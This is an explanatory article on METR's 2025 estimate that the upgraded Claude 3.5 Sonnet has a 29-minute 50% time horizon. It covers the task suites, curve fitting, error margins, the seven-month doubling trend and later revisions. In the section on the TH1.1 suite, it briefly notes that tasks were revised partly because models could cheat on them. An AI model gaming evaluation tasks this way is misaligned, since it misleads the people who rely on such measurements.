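# The half-hour time horizon of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in METR's 2025 study

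## The model, the study and the half-hour figure

In March 2025 the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, had a 50% time horizon of 28.98 minutes. This means METR expected the model to succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 29 minutes. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure in an appendix, alongside 9.17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 39.21 minutes for o1, also from OpenAI.

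METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests whether AI models can do dangerous things on their own, such as mounting cyberattacks or carrying out AI research without people. It wanted a measure that would rise smoothly as models improved. Ordinary benchmarks, which report the percentage of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right, do this badly because models soon get nearly everything right, and 60% on one benchmark has no clear relation to 60% on another. Kwa and colleagues instead gave each model a time horizon, measured in human working time, which put GPT-2, a 2019 model that could manage only tasks of a few words, on the same scale as the models of 2025. They concluded that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one of the models on their chart.

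### Two models, one name

Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, according to US AISI (2024), the American government's AI Safety Institute, which tested it before release. Anthropic gave it the same name as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it had released in June. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* uses "the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in its text and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)" in its tables. METR adopted the second label and added "(Old)" for the June model. Two days after the release, METR's Beth Barnes showed preliminary results for the new model in a talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, and asked Anthropic to fix its naming schemes, which had made the graphs hard to label.

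The half-hour figure is for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Kwa and colleagues put the original at 18.22 minutes. The two models are easy to confuse even in their paper, where a table of results on a handful of coding problems from METR's own software has a column headed just "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Only the surrounding text makes clear that the results belong to the upgraded model.

The original and upgraded models share a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, the point at which their training data ends. The upgraded model's relevant gains are in agentic work, where a model takes many steps by itself and corrects its own errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, Anthropic measured 49.0% for the upgraded model and 33.4% for the original. On the company's internal coding test, the scores were 78% and 64%. Anthropic gave more publicity to the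 model's new ability to operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse, but this doesn't affect METR's figure because none of METR's tasks needs a mouse.

### What the figure measures

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. A task's human time is the time METR assigns to it, usually an average of the times taken by the skilled people, known as baseliners, who completed it. METR predicts the chance of success by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which is about a fifth as long.

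METR describes the time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty in the questions and answers on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current estimates. The time the model itself spends on a task does not affect the horizon. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

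METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may solve some of them every time, others only sometimes, and some never. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a later model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues also found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, despite its 29-minute horizon, could complete some tasks that take people more than four hours.

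### The tasks

The estimate depends on a fixed suite of 170 tasks that Kwa and colleagues assembled from three collections. The suite is now called TH1 to distinguish it from the larger one that METR introduced in January 2026.

| Collection | Number of tasks | Human time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
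| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended machine-learning research engineering |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of a programmer's work |

HCAST stands for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks. Each task consists of written instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. METR keeps most of the tasks private to keep them out of the data companies use to train models. The seven RE-Bench problems are much harder. One involves rewriting a training script so that it runs faster without changing what it does.

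SWAA, or Software Atomic Actions, contains the shortest tasks. One question lists four file names and asks which file is most likely to contain a password (the answer is credentials.txt). METR wrote these tasks because models from before 2023 failed every task in the other two collections that took a person more than a minute, so their results could not be used to tell the models apart. SWAA matters much less for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its tasks take a person at most 30 seconds and RE-Bench tasks take at least eight hours, so every task near the half-hour mark comes from HCAST.

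Two example tasks in the paper fall on either side of half an hour. In the shorter one, which takes a human 9 minutes, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular dynamics simulation that uses the oxDNA package. In the longer one, which takes 56 minutes, the agent has to work out from example files how to convert one data format into another, then write a Python script that does the conversion. Kwa and colleagues describe tasks of about ten minutes as roughly the easiest meaningful steps in a real software project, and tasks of about an hour as the shortest that could count as worthwhile projects on their own. By that description, a half-hour task is a substantial step in a project but slightly too small to be a project itself.

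All the tasks are tidier than typical office work. A program can score them, they need little knowledge of any particular company or codebase, and none involves working with other people or agents. METR also had people complete every task at least once to make sure the instructions were sufficient.

### How METR ran the model

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, METR runs it in a scaffold, a program that executes the model's commands and returns whatever the computer prints. The model and scaffold together make up an agent. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in METR's basic scaffold, modular-public. At each step, the model reasons in writing and issues one command in Python or in Bash, the language of the Linux command line. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. The scaffold trims the record of earlier steps when it grows too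 long for the model to read, and it contains no hints for particular tasks. For the SWAA questions, which need no commands, METR used a simple prompt.

In one debugging exercise, the upgraded model first put its new code in the wrong place. It tried several times to repair the file with a command-line editing tool, but each attempt introduced indentation errors or duplicated a function. It then rewrote the whole file from scratch, which worked. Kwa and colleagues cite the run as an example of recovery from mistakes, and contrast it with a run by an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, which never got past a misplaced backslash.

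METR ran each agent about eight times on each task, which makes well over a thousand attempts for one model. The number of runs per task is approximate because some crashed for technical reasons. METR then scored each result as a success or failure, using a threshold for tasks that award partial scores.

The choice of scaffold can change the result. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks each on getting good performance from o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. The upgraded model therefore had no such tuning of its own, though it may have benefited from the work on its predecessor. Kwa and colleagues consider their results a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do.

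### METR's earlier figures

METR had already published longer durations for both Claude models. In October 2024 it reported that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed about as well as people with 35 minutes per task. In January 2025 it put the upgraded model at about one hour. Both figures came from an older suite of 77 autonomy tasks and a different calculation, in which METR found the time limit within which people finished the same share of the whole suite as the model. Barnes had shown the idea in the October talk, using lines across a graph of model scores to mark what a person would achieve under a given limit.

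Suppose a model completes 40% of a suite, and people who have to stop after 45 minutes also complete 40% of it. The model's figure is then 45 minutes. This calculation counts a success on a four-hour task the same as a success on a five-minute one. It doesn't take into account how the model's chances of success fall as tasks get longer, which is what the 50% time horizon is derived from.

The upgraded model's figure fell from an hour to 29 minutes, and the original model's fell in almost the same proportion, from 35 minutes to 18. The upgraded model's figure was about 1.7 times the original's on the old measure and 1.6 times on the new. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the upgraded model had got worse or that METR had found it overrated.

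METR switched methods between January and March. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), a February report on a Chinese model, already uses a fitted curve and its 50% point, with 76 of the 77 older tasks plus the seven from RE-Bench. It gives DeepSeek-V3 a horizon of 30 minutes, about the same as the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and shorter than the upgraded version's. A month later, METR put the original's horizon at 18 minutes. It had changed the tasks and parts of the procedure in between, which is a good reason not to mix figures from different METR reports even when they use the same definition.

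The February report is unclear about what DeepSeek-V3's result measures. METR describes it in one place as a 50% chance of success on 30-minute tasks, and in another as what baseliners "can achieve in slightly over 30 minutes", which sounds like the older comparison with people under a time limit.

Another 30-minute figure in METR's material on the upgraded model is close to the 28.98-minute time horizon only by coincidence. For the research-engineering tasks in the October talk, METR split the agent's eight hours into separate attempts, chose 30 minutes as the length of each, and kept the best one. Scores rose considerably, and more for the upgraded model than for the original.

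Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

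## How task results become a time horizon

METR reads the figure of 28.98 minutes off a success curve, which gives the model's chance of success at each human time.

### From scores to a curve

The SWAA questions and most HCAST tasks are scored as pass or fail. Other tasks are scored on a continuous scale, for example by how far the error of a machine-learning model is reduced, and METR counts a score as a pass if it reaches a threshold. For HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target score that baseliners also had to reach, and for RE-Bench tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

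An agent that gets most of the way to the threshold is scored as a failure. This affects the RE-Bench problems most, because models of the time made partial progress on them but seldom matched people. When Kwa and colleagues tried giving credit for partial scores, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next model in the series, rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They think this overstates what the model can do, because averaging half marks is easier than matching people half the time.

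METR then weights the tasks, because many belong to families of similar tasks and a model that can do one member of a family can often do the others. Each task gets a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A task in a family of its own has a weight of 1, and each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so that whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The square root is a compromise between treating all tasks equally and treating all families equally. The choice makes little difference to the results. Alexander Barry, who tested many such choices for METR in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), found that dropping the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

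The success curve has the formula

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's human time, and the fit has to find h and β. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, close to 0 for large negative numbers and close to 1 for large positive ones. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because human time enters as a logarithm, going from 5 minutes to 10 lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 5 hours to 10.

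METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, counting each task by its weight. It fits each model separately, so the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon doesn't depend on how any other model performed.

Kwa and colleagues adapted the formula from item response theory, a statistical method used in standardised exams. Exam boards usually estimate a question's difficulty from the candidates' answers. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time it takes humans, and estimates only the model's ability and slope. The time horizon is therefore measured in minutes, and its reliability depends on how well human time predicts a task's difficulty for a model.

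### A worked example

Take h = 29 minutes and an illustrative β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that one unit is one doubling of human time. (With natural logarithms, β would be 0.87 and the curve would be the same.)

An 8-minute task is 1.86 doublings shorter than the horizon. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.11, and σ(1.11) is a predicted chance of success of about 75%. A four-hour task is 3.05 doublings longer than the horizon, which gives σ(−1.83), or about 14%. For the previous section's two examples, the 9-minute simulation bug and the 56-minute data conversion, the predicted chances are 73% and 36%.

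The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. The logistic function reaches 80% at 1.39, and dividing 1.39 by the slope of 0.6 per doubling gives 2.31 doublings. Halving the 50% horizon of 29 minutes 2.31 times gives just under 6 minutes.

The illustrative slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.54 and 0.69. That ratio puts the upgraded model's 80% horizon between 5 and 7 minutes. The example also comes close to the model's results at both ends of the suite. The model succeeded in 99% of its runs on the SWAA questions, where the curve gives between 97% and almost 100%. It succeeded in 11% of its runs on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, where the curve gives 8%. The fit is rougher around the one-minute mark, where SWAA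 ends and HCAST begins. Kwa and colleagues saw success rates jump there instead of falling smoothly.

### The margin of error

A different set of 170 tasks would have produced a different horizon. To estimate how different, Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap, a method that treats the existing tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks METR might have chosen. In each round, a computer draws task families at random from the suite, putting each one back, so that some families turn up more than once and others not at all. In the same way, it draws tasks from each chosen family and then the model's runs from each chosen task. It fits a new curve to the runs it drew and records the horizon. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval.

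Resampling only runs, and not tasks, would make the estimate look much more precise than it is, because repeated runs of one task mostly end the same way. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian measured this in METR's later data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information about a model than one run of each of eight tasks.

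The program also has to recalculate the weights in every round. METR's code at one point failed to do this, and METR gave the problem to several models as a test of real programming work. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on all five attempts.

The intervals for two neighbouring models are a good guide to the margin of error for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR (2026) lists an interval of 4.2 to 18.1 minutes for GPT-4o, whose horizon is 9.2 minutes, and one of 28 to 94 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon is 56 minutes. Both run from about half the estimate to somewhat under double. The same proportions around the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 28.98 minutes give a range of roughly 14 to 55 minutes. This range is an inference, not METR's computed interval for the model, but it agrees with a January note on the limits of the measure, in which METR (2026) put its error bars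 in general at about a factor of two in each direction.

That range includes the horizons of both the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 18 minutes, and o1, at 39. The order of the three models is still more certain than the overlap suggests, because much of the error is common to all of them. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, and if METR chose easy ones, every model's horizon would come out too long. Kwa and colleagues measured how much better or worse each model did on each task than its curve predicted, and found an average correlation of 0.40 between models. The errors therefore partly cancel when two models are compared.

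METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves all the points up or down together and doesn't change the slope. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single point. Their interval for the doubling time extends only about 19% either way. The trend also spans almost 11 doublings, from two seconds for GPT-2 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even a twofold error at one end would change the slope by only about a tenth.

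METR describes the error bars on comparisons between two models as only a bit smaller than those on single estimates, and sees little point in worrying about differences of 10% or 20%. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's time horizon is about 60% longer than the original's, a difference large enough to take seriously, though the ratio is still imprecise.

### A half-life for agents

The bootstrap takes the logistic curve for granted, and other curves are possible. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute of human time, however far it has already got, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in any minute. Its chance of success is then

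p = 2^(−t/h)

and the time horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's reasoning is that a long task is a chain of steps and a failure at any one of them sinks the whole. He drew the curve over METR's results for six agents and found that it fitted some better than the logistic curve and others worse. Overall it did about as well with one fitted number instead of two. Ord called the evidence suggestive and asked for a proper statistical comparison.

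For short tasks the two curves are hard to tell apart. With a half-life of 29 minutes, the chance of success at 8 minutes is 83%, and the 80% horizon is about 9 minutes instead of 6. At four hours, Ord's formula gives a 0.3% chance of success, while the logistic example gives 14%. At eight hours, Ord's formula gives about one success in 100,000 runs. A single half-life of 29 minutes can't account for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on long tasks, because the model completed some tasks of more than four hours and succeeded in about one in nine of its runs on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks.

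Success rates can fall more slowly on long tasks than a single half-life predicts if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord raises this possibility in a footnote: some tasks may be easier per minute than others, and averaging fast and slow decay produces a curve with a thicker tail. If the model had a half-life of 11 minutes on half of the tasks of every length and two hours on the other half, its overall success rate would still cross 50% at about 29 minutes. On longer tasks, its success rate would be higher than a single 29-minute half-life predicts, because it would still complete many of the easier ones.

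| Human time | Logistic curve, β = 0.6 | One half-life of 29 minutes | Half-lives of 11 minutes and 2 hours, mixed equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 75% | 83% | 78% |
| 29 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 14% | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| 8 hours | 8% | 0.001% | 3% |

Every task in this invented mixture follows Ord's rule, yet the mixture comes close to the logistic curve at four hours. The model's successes on long tasks rule out a single half-life for the whole suite, but they don't show whether the failure rate is constant within each task.

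The logistic curve's 14% success rate at four hours is also an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task often agree, so the 14% probably reflects a few four-hour tasks that the model can usually do and many that it can't.

### The flat stretch below half an hour

The logistic curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks, with results from 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. In the fuller of their two versions, they also estimated each task's own difficulty from how all the models did on it.

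The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flat stretch may be partly due to people spending much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions, which adds to the human time without making the task harder.

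To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families, fitted their curves to the rest, and predicted the missing results. Both of their curves did better on all 12 measures of accuracy than a version of METR's logistic curve with one slope for all models. That version had itself done better than METR's usual one on 11 of the 12. For most individual models, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the bend comes from the pooled results.

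The largest corrections were to six models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. When tasks that take humans longer are hardly more difficult, a model's success rate hardly changes with task length, so its success curve is almost level where it crosses 50%, the point that defines the horizon. A slight gain in ability can then make the horizon much longer.

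The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29-minute horizon is at the upper edge of the flat stretch, above the models that needed the most correction. Its exact position is uncertain because the 29 minutes come from the original suite and the flat stretch from the enlarged one. But the whole increase from the original model's 18 minutes to 29 falls within the stretch, so the upgrade may have been a smaller advance in ability than the same 1.6-fold increase would be for a model with a horizon of several hours.

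Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version also gives each model an ability score based on all its results, with no conversion into minutes. When they rescaled these scores to METR's axis, the scores matched METR's chart almost exactly (R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Their own corrected time horizons matched it less well. They conclude that METR's curve may unintentionally measure general ability on the suite more than the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. This supports the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's place among the other models more than it supports a literal reading of its 29-minute time horizon.

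### Later checks and a correction

Barry fitted about a dozen kinds of curve to METR's results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, the choice of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. A handful of failures on very easy tasks were part of the problem. Such failures are almost impossible under the logistic curve, so when they happen, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9.

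Other models were generally less sensitive than Opus 4.6, whose horizon was close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, leaving few harder tasks to constrain its curve. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet has plenty of tasks on both sides of its horizon. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice about curves.

The review followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's fitting procedure. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure included regularisation, which penalised steep slopes and made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The penalty had made the weakest models' horizons too short and the strongest models' too long, with little effect on those in between.

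METR calculated the 28.98-minute horizon with the penalty still in place. The 80% horizon is less certain, because a curve that is too shallow drops below 80% too early. This error affected earlier models' 80% horizons more than recent ones. Errors in the human times also make 80% horizons too short. Barry roughly estimates that correcting for them would lengthen these horizons by about 20%, though the true amount could be anywhere from nothing to 50%. The upgraded model's 80% horizon of 5 to 7 minutes is therefore probably somewhat too short.

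## How the point fits the seven-month doubling trend

METR's chart plots time horizons against release dates. Its trend line is fitted to 11 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the ninth.

### The line and the model's distance from it

Kwa and colleagues fitted the line by ordinary least squares. It has the form

log h = a + b × d

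where h is a model's time horizon and d is its release date. The method picks the a and b that make the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. With logarithms to base 2, b is the number of doublings per day, and 1/b is the doubling time. In the March 2025 version of the paper this came to 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. "Seven months" is the rounded figure.

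The web page *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces METR's TH1 horizons and release dates, so the trend line can be redrawn. Its figures differ slightly from those in the March paper, and it lists 29.6 minutes for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 28.98. A least-squares fit to the 11 leading models again gives a doubling time of 212 days and puts the line at 27 minutes on 22 October 2024. The model is therefore 7% above the line on the March estimate and 9% above it on the later one. Anthropic released it three or four weeks before the trend would have reached the model's horizon.

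A gap of 7% is tiny beside an error of up to a factor of two in the horizon itself. Three of the model's four neighbours are further from the line:

| Model | Release date | Time horizon (minutes) | Line on that date (minutes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.17 | 16 | −43% |
| Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 18.22 | 18 | +1% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 28.98 | 27 | +7% |
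| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39.21 | 31 | +25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 59 | 41 | +45% |

Over nine months, the models went from well below the trend line to well above it, so the horizon was rising faster than the long-run trend. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is close to the line partly because it was released near the middle of that rise.

The point also has little influence on the slope. In a least-squares fit, a point has more weight the further its date is from the average date, here May 2023. GPT-2 and GPT-3 together have about two-thirds of the weight, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet has about 5%. Leaving it out changes the doubling time by less than a day. Even with a large error in this model's horizon, METR would still have arrived at seven months.

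### Rates between neighbours

Doubling times calculated from two models on the chart vary a great deal depending on which two are chosen. From the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the upgraded one, the horizon grew 1.59-fold in 124 days, which is one doubling every 185 days. From GPT-4o to the upgraded Sonnet, the doubling time is 98 days, and from the upgraded Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is 122 days. The horizon also doubled in the 38 days between the releases of GPT-4o and the original Sonnet, which is not plausible as a trend.

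These models were released close together, so a small error in either horizon greatly changes the estimated doubling time. If the ratio between the horizons of the two Claude 3.5 Sonnets were off by 10%, the doubling time would be 154 or 240 days instead of 185.

The order of the models is more robust than the rates. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also from Epoch AI, lists scores of 128.3 for GPT-4o, 130.0 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 134.1 for the upgraded one, 141.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 142.3 for o1. This matches METR's order except for the last two, which are nearly level on Epoch's index. o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, is a point ahead of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's index, but METR gave it a shorter horizon,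 22 minutes. Epoch's intervals for the two models overlap almost completely, so this is hardly a conflict.

### Early signs of acceleration

Before METR found the seven-month trend, its exploratory work for the paper suggested a faster one. Kwa and colleagues measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone. The horizon seemed to double about every six months, with very wide error bars because only two of the models dated from 2023. When they kept only the 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months. A forecast that changed so much with the starting year was of little use, which was one reason METR wrote the SWAA tasks and extended the trend back to GPT-2.

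The March paper still reported the faster rate, a doubling every 104 days for the 2024 models, but Kwa and colleagues had too few models to tell whether it was real and left a formal test for a change of slope to future work. The later TH1 figures show that the estimate depends heavily on one model. A line through the five leading models of 2024 gives a doubling time of 111 days, but leaving out GPT-4o, which came first and had an unusually short horizon, raises it to 151 days. Some of the apparent speed may also come from the flat stretch below 30 minutes.

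OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, made chance a less plausible explanation. Kwa and colleagues added it to a later version of the paper, where its horizon is 110 minutes, compared with about 48 minutes on the trend line through earlier models at its release date. They calculated that a model so far above the long-run trend would be unlikely if the trend had continued (p = 0.006). The overall doubling time fell only from 212 days to 207, because it depends heavily on the models of 2019 and 2020.

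Epoch AI later found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024, the month Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The timing doesn't establish that this model was the cause. On Epoch's own index, the acceleration was 90% and came in April 2024, so the date is imprecise. Epoch links both accelerations to the rise of reasoning models and to the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

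### What the revised suite changed

By the end of 2025 METR had tested many newer models on the original suite, and the long-run doubling time had fallen from 212 days to 196. In January 2026 it introduced an updated version, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could cheat. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute.

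| Models in the fit | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The unchanged doubling time of 196 days is only limited support for the trend, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It reused their old horizons in the long-run fit for TH1.1, and those points influence the slope most.

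The recent trends became steeper because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The first GPT-4's horizon fell by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the November 2023 version's fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR explains the changes by saying that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it concedes that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite.

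On the original suite, the interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 included 196 days, so a steady seven-month doubling was still possible, but the TH1.1 interval excludes that figure. METR's intervals account only for variation in the sample of tasks and runs, though, and don't account for chance in which models companies released. METR also calculated these rates before its March 2026 correction, which probably lengthened the recent doubling times by a few per cent.

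METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models for TH1.1. Its announcement lists only some of them, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not on the list, so the model has no established TH1.1 value. Its horizon on the original suite is about 29 minutes (28.98 in the March paper, 29.6 in the later TH1 data). The new suite might well give a lower figure. GPT-4o dropped from 9 minutes to about 5, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose slightly, from 56 to 60, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls between the two in both date and ability.

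GPT-4o's drop shows why combining results from the two suites is misleading. On the same tasks, the move from Vivaria to Inspect alone cut its horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, apparently because the old scaffold suited it better. Comparing a TH1 figure for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a TH1.1 figure for GPT-4o gives a bigger advance than METR measured on either suite.

### Eighteen months later

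METR's trend can be checked against later models. The forecasts below start from a time horizon of 28.98 minutes on 22 October 2024 and apply METR's two doubling times from March 2025, the long-run 212 days and the doubtful 104 days.

| Later model | 212-day forecast | 104-day forecast | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1 h 15 min | 3 h 20 min | 2 h 18 min on TH1, 3 h 34 min on TH1.1 |
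| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 1 h 45 min | 6 h 50 min | 4 h 49 min on TH1, 5 h 20 min on TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 2 h 45 min | about 17 h | over 16 h on TH1.1 |

Forecasts based on the seven-month doubling are too low every time, and the gap widens. Error in the starting point can't explain the gap. Even starting from 55 minutes, the top of the rough range for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling every 212 days gives only about five hours by April 2026. Going from 29 minutes to 16 hours over the same period requires a doubling every 105 days or less.

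The close match between 17 hours and "over 16" is partly luck. The 104-day forecast was too high for Claude Opus 4.5, and for GPT-5 it was too high or slightly too low depending on the suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The true figure could be well above 16 hours, in which case a doubling time of 104 days was too long.

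The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) read TH1.1 as confirmation that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold on the original trend. Its author thought growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the companies' computing power and became expensive to scale up further. A commenter pointed out that the 80% horizons already seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3. Other commenters took this as a sign that noise was inflating the newest 50% horizons, and one cited a METR researcher who had said something similar about Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview shows no slowdown, though METR's warning limits how far it can be relied on.

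### Could another curve fit as well?

A straight line on a logarithmic chart means exponential growth, and critics have asked whether the data rule out other curves. Kwa and colleagues tried a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, and both fitted badly. The exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They decided against curves with more parameters because 11 models were too few to estimate those parameters reliably.

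That does not rule out a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself increases, because it looks just like an ordinary exponential when the increase is slow. Nor does it rule out an S-shaped curve that will later level off, since the first part of such a curve also looks exponential. METR replies that it has seen no sign of levelling off, and that when an S-curve is fitted to its left half alone, small changes in the data greatly change the predicted ceiling. This is a fair reason not to forecast a plateau, but it is not evidence against faster-than-exponential growth or a line that bends upwards in 2024. METR's comparison of curves also covers models only up to March 2025.

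The time horizon of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't show which trend to believe either. On the model's release date in October 2024, the long-run line is at 27 minutes and the line through the five leading models of 2024 is at 31. The model is between them, at 29. The trends are only four minutes apart on that date, so no plausible improvement in the measurement of this one model would have distinguished them, although they differ by about 12 hours in April 2026.

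### Fourteen tasks

In December 2025 the LessWrong user shash42 argued that people were reading too much into the chart. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 tasks in the original suite were in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and on none of those lasting two to four. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had been wary of training its models on such a hazardous skill. HCAST's task descriptions are also public, so a company could train on similar problems and lengthen its model's horizon, intentionally or not.

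The post then argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. Using only each model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope, shash42 could reproduce the trend without knowing which tasks a model got right.

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied in the comments that other curves also give an exponential trend, and showed one. Another commenter had estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and found wider intervals but a similar trend. shash42 accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter. The employee's explanation for the exponential trend was that METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

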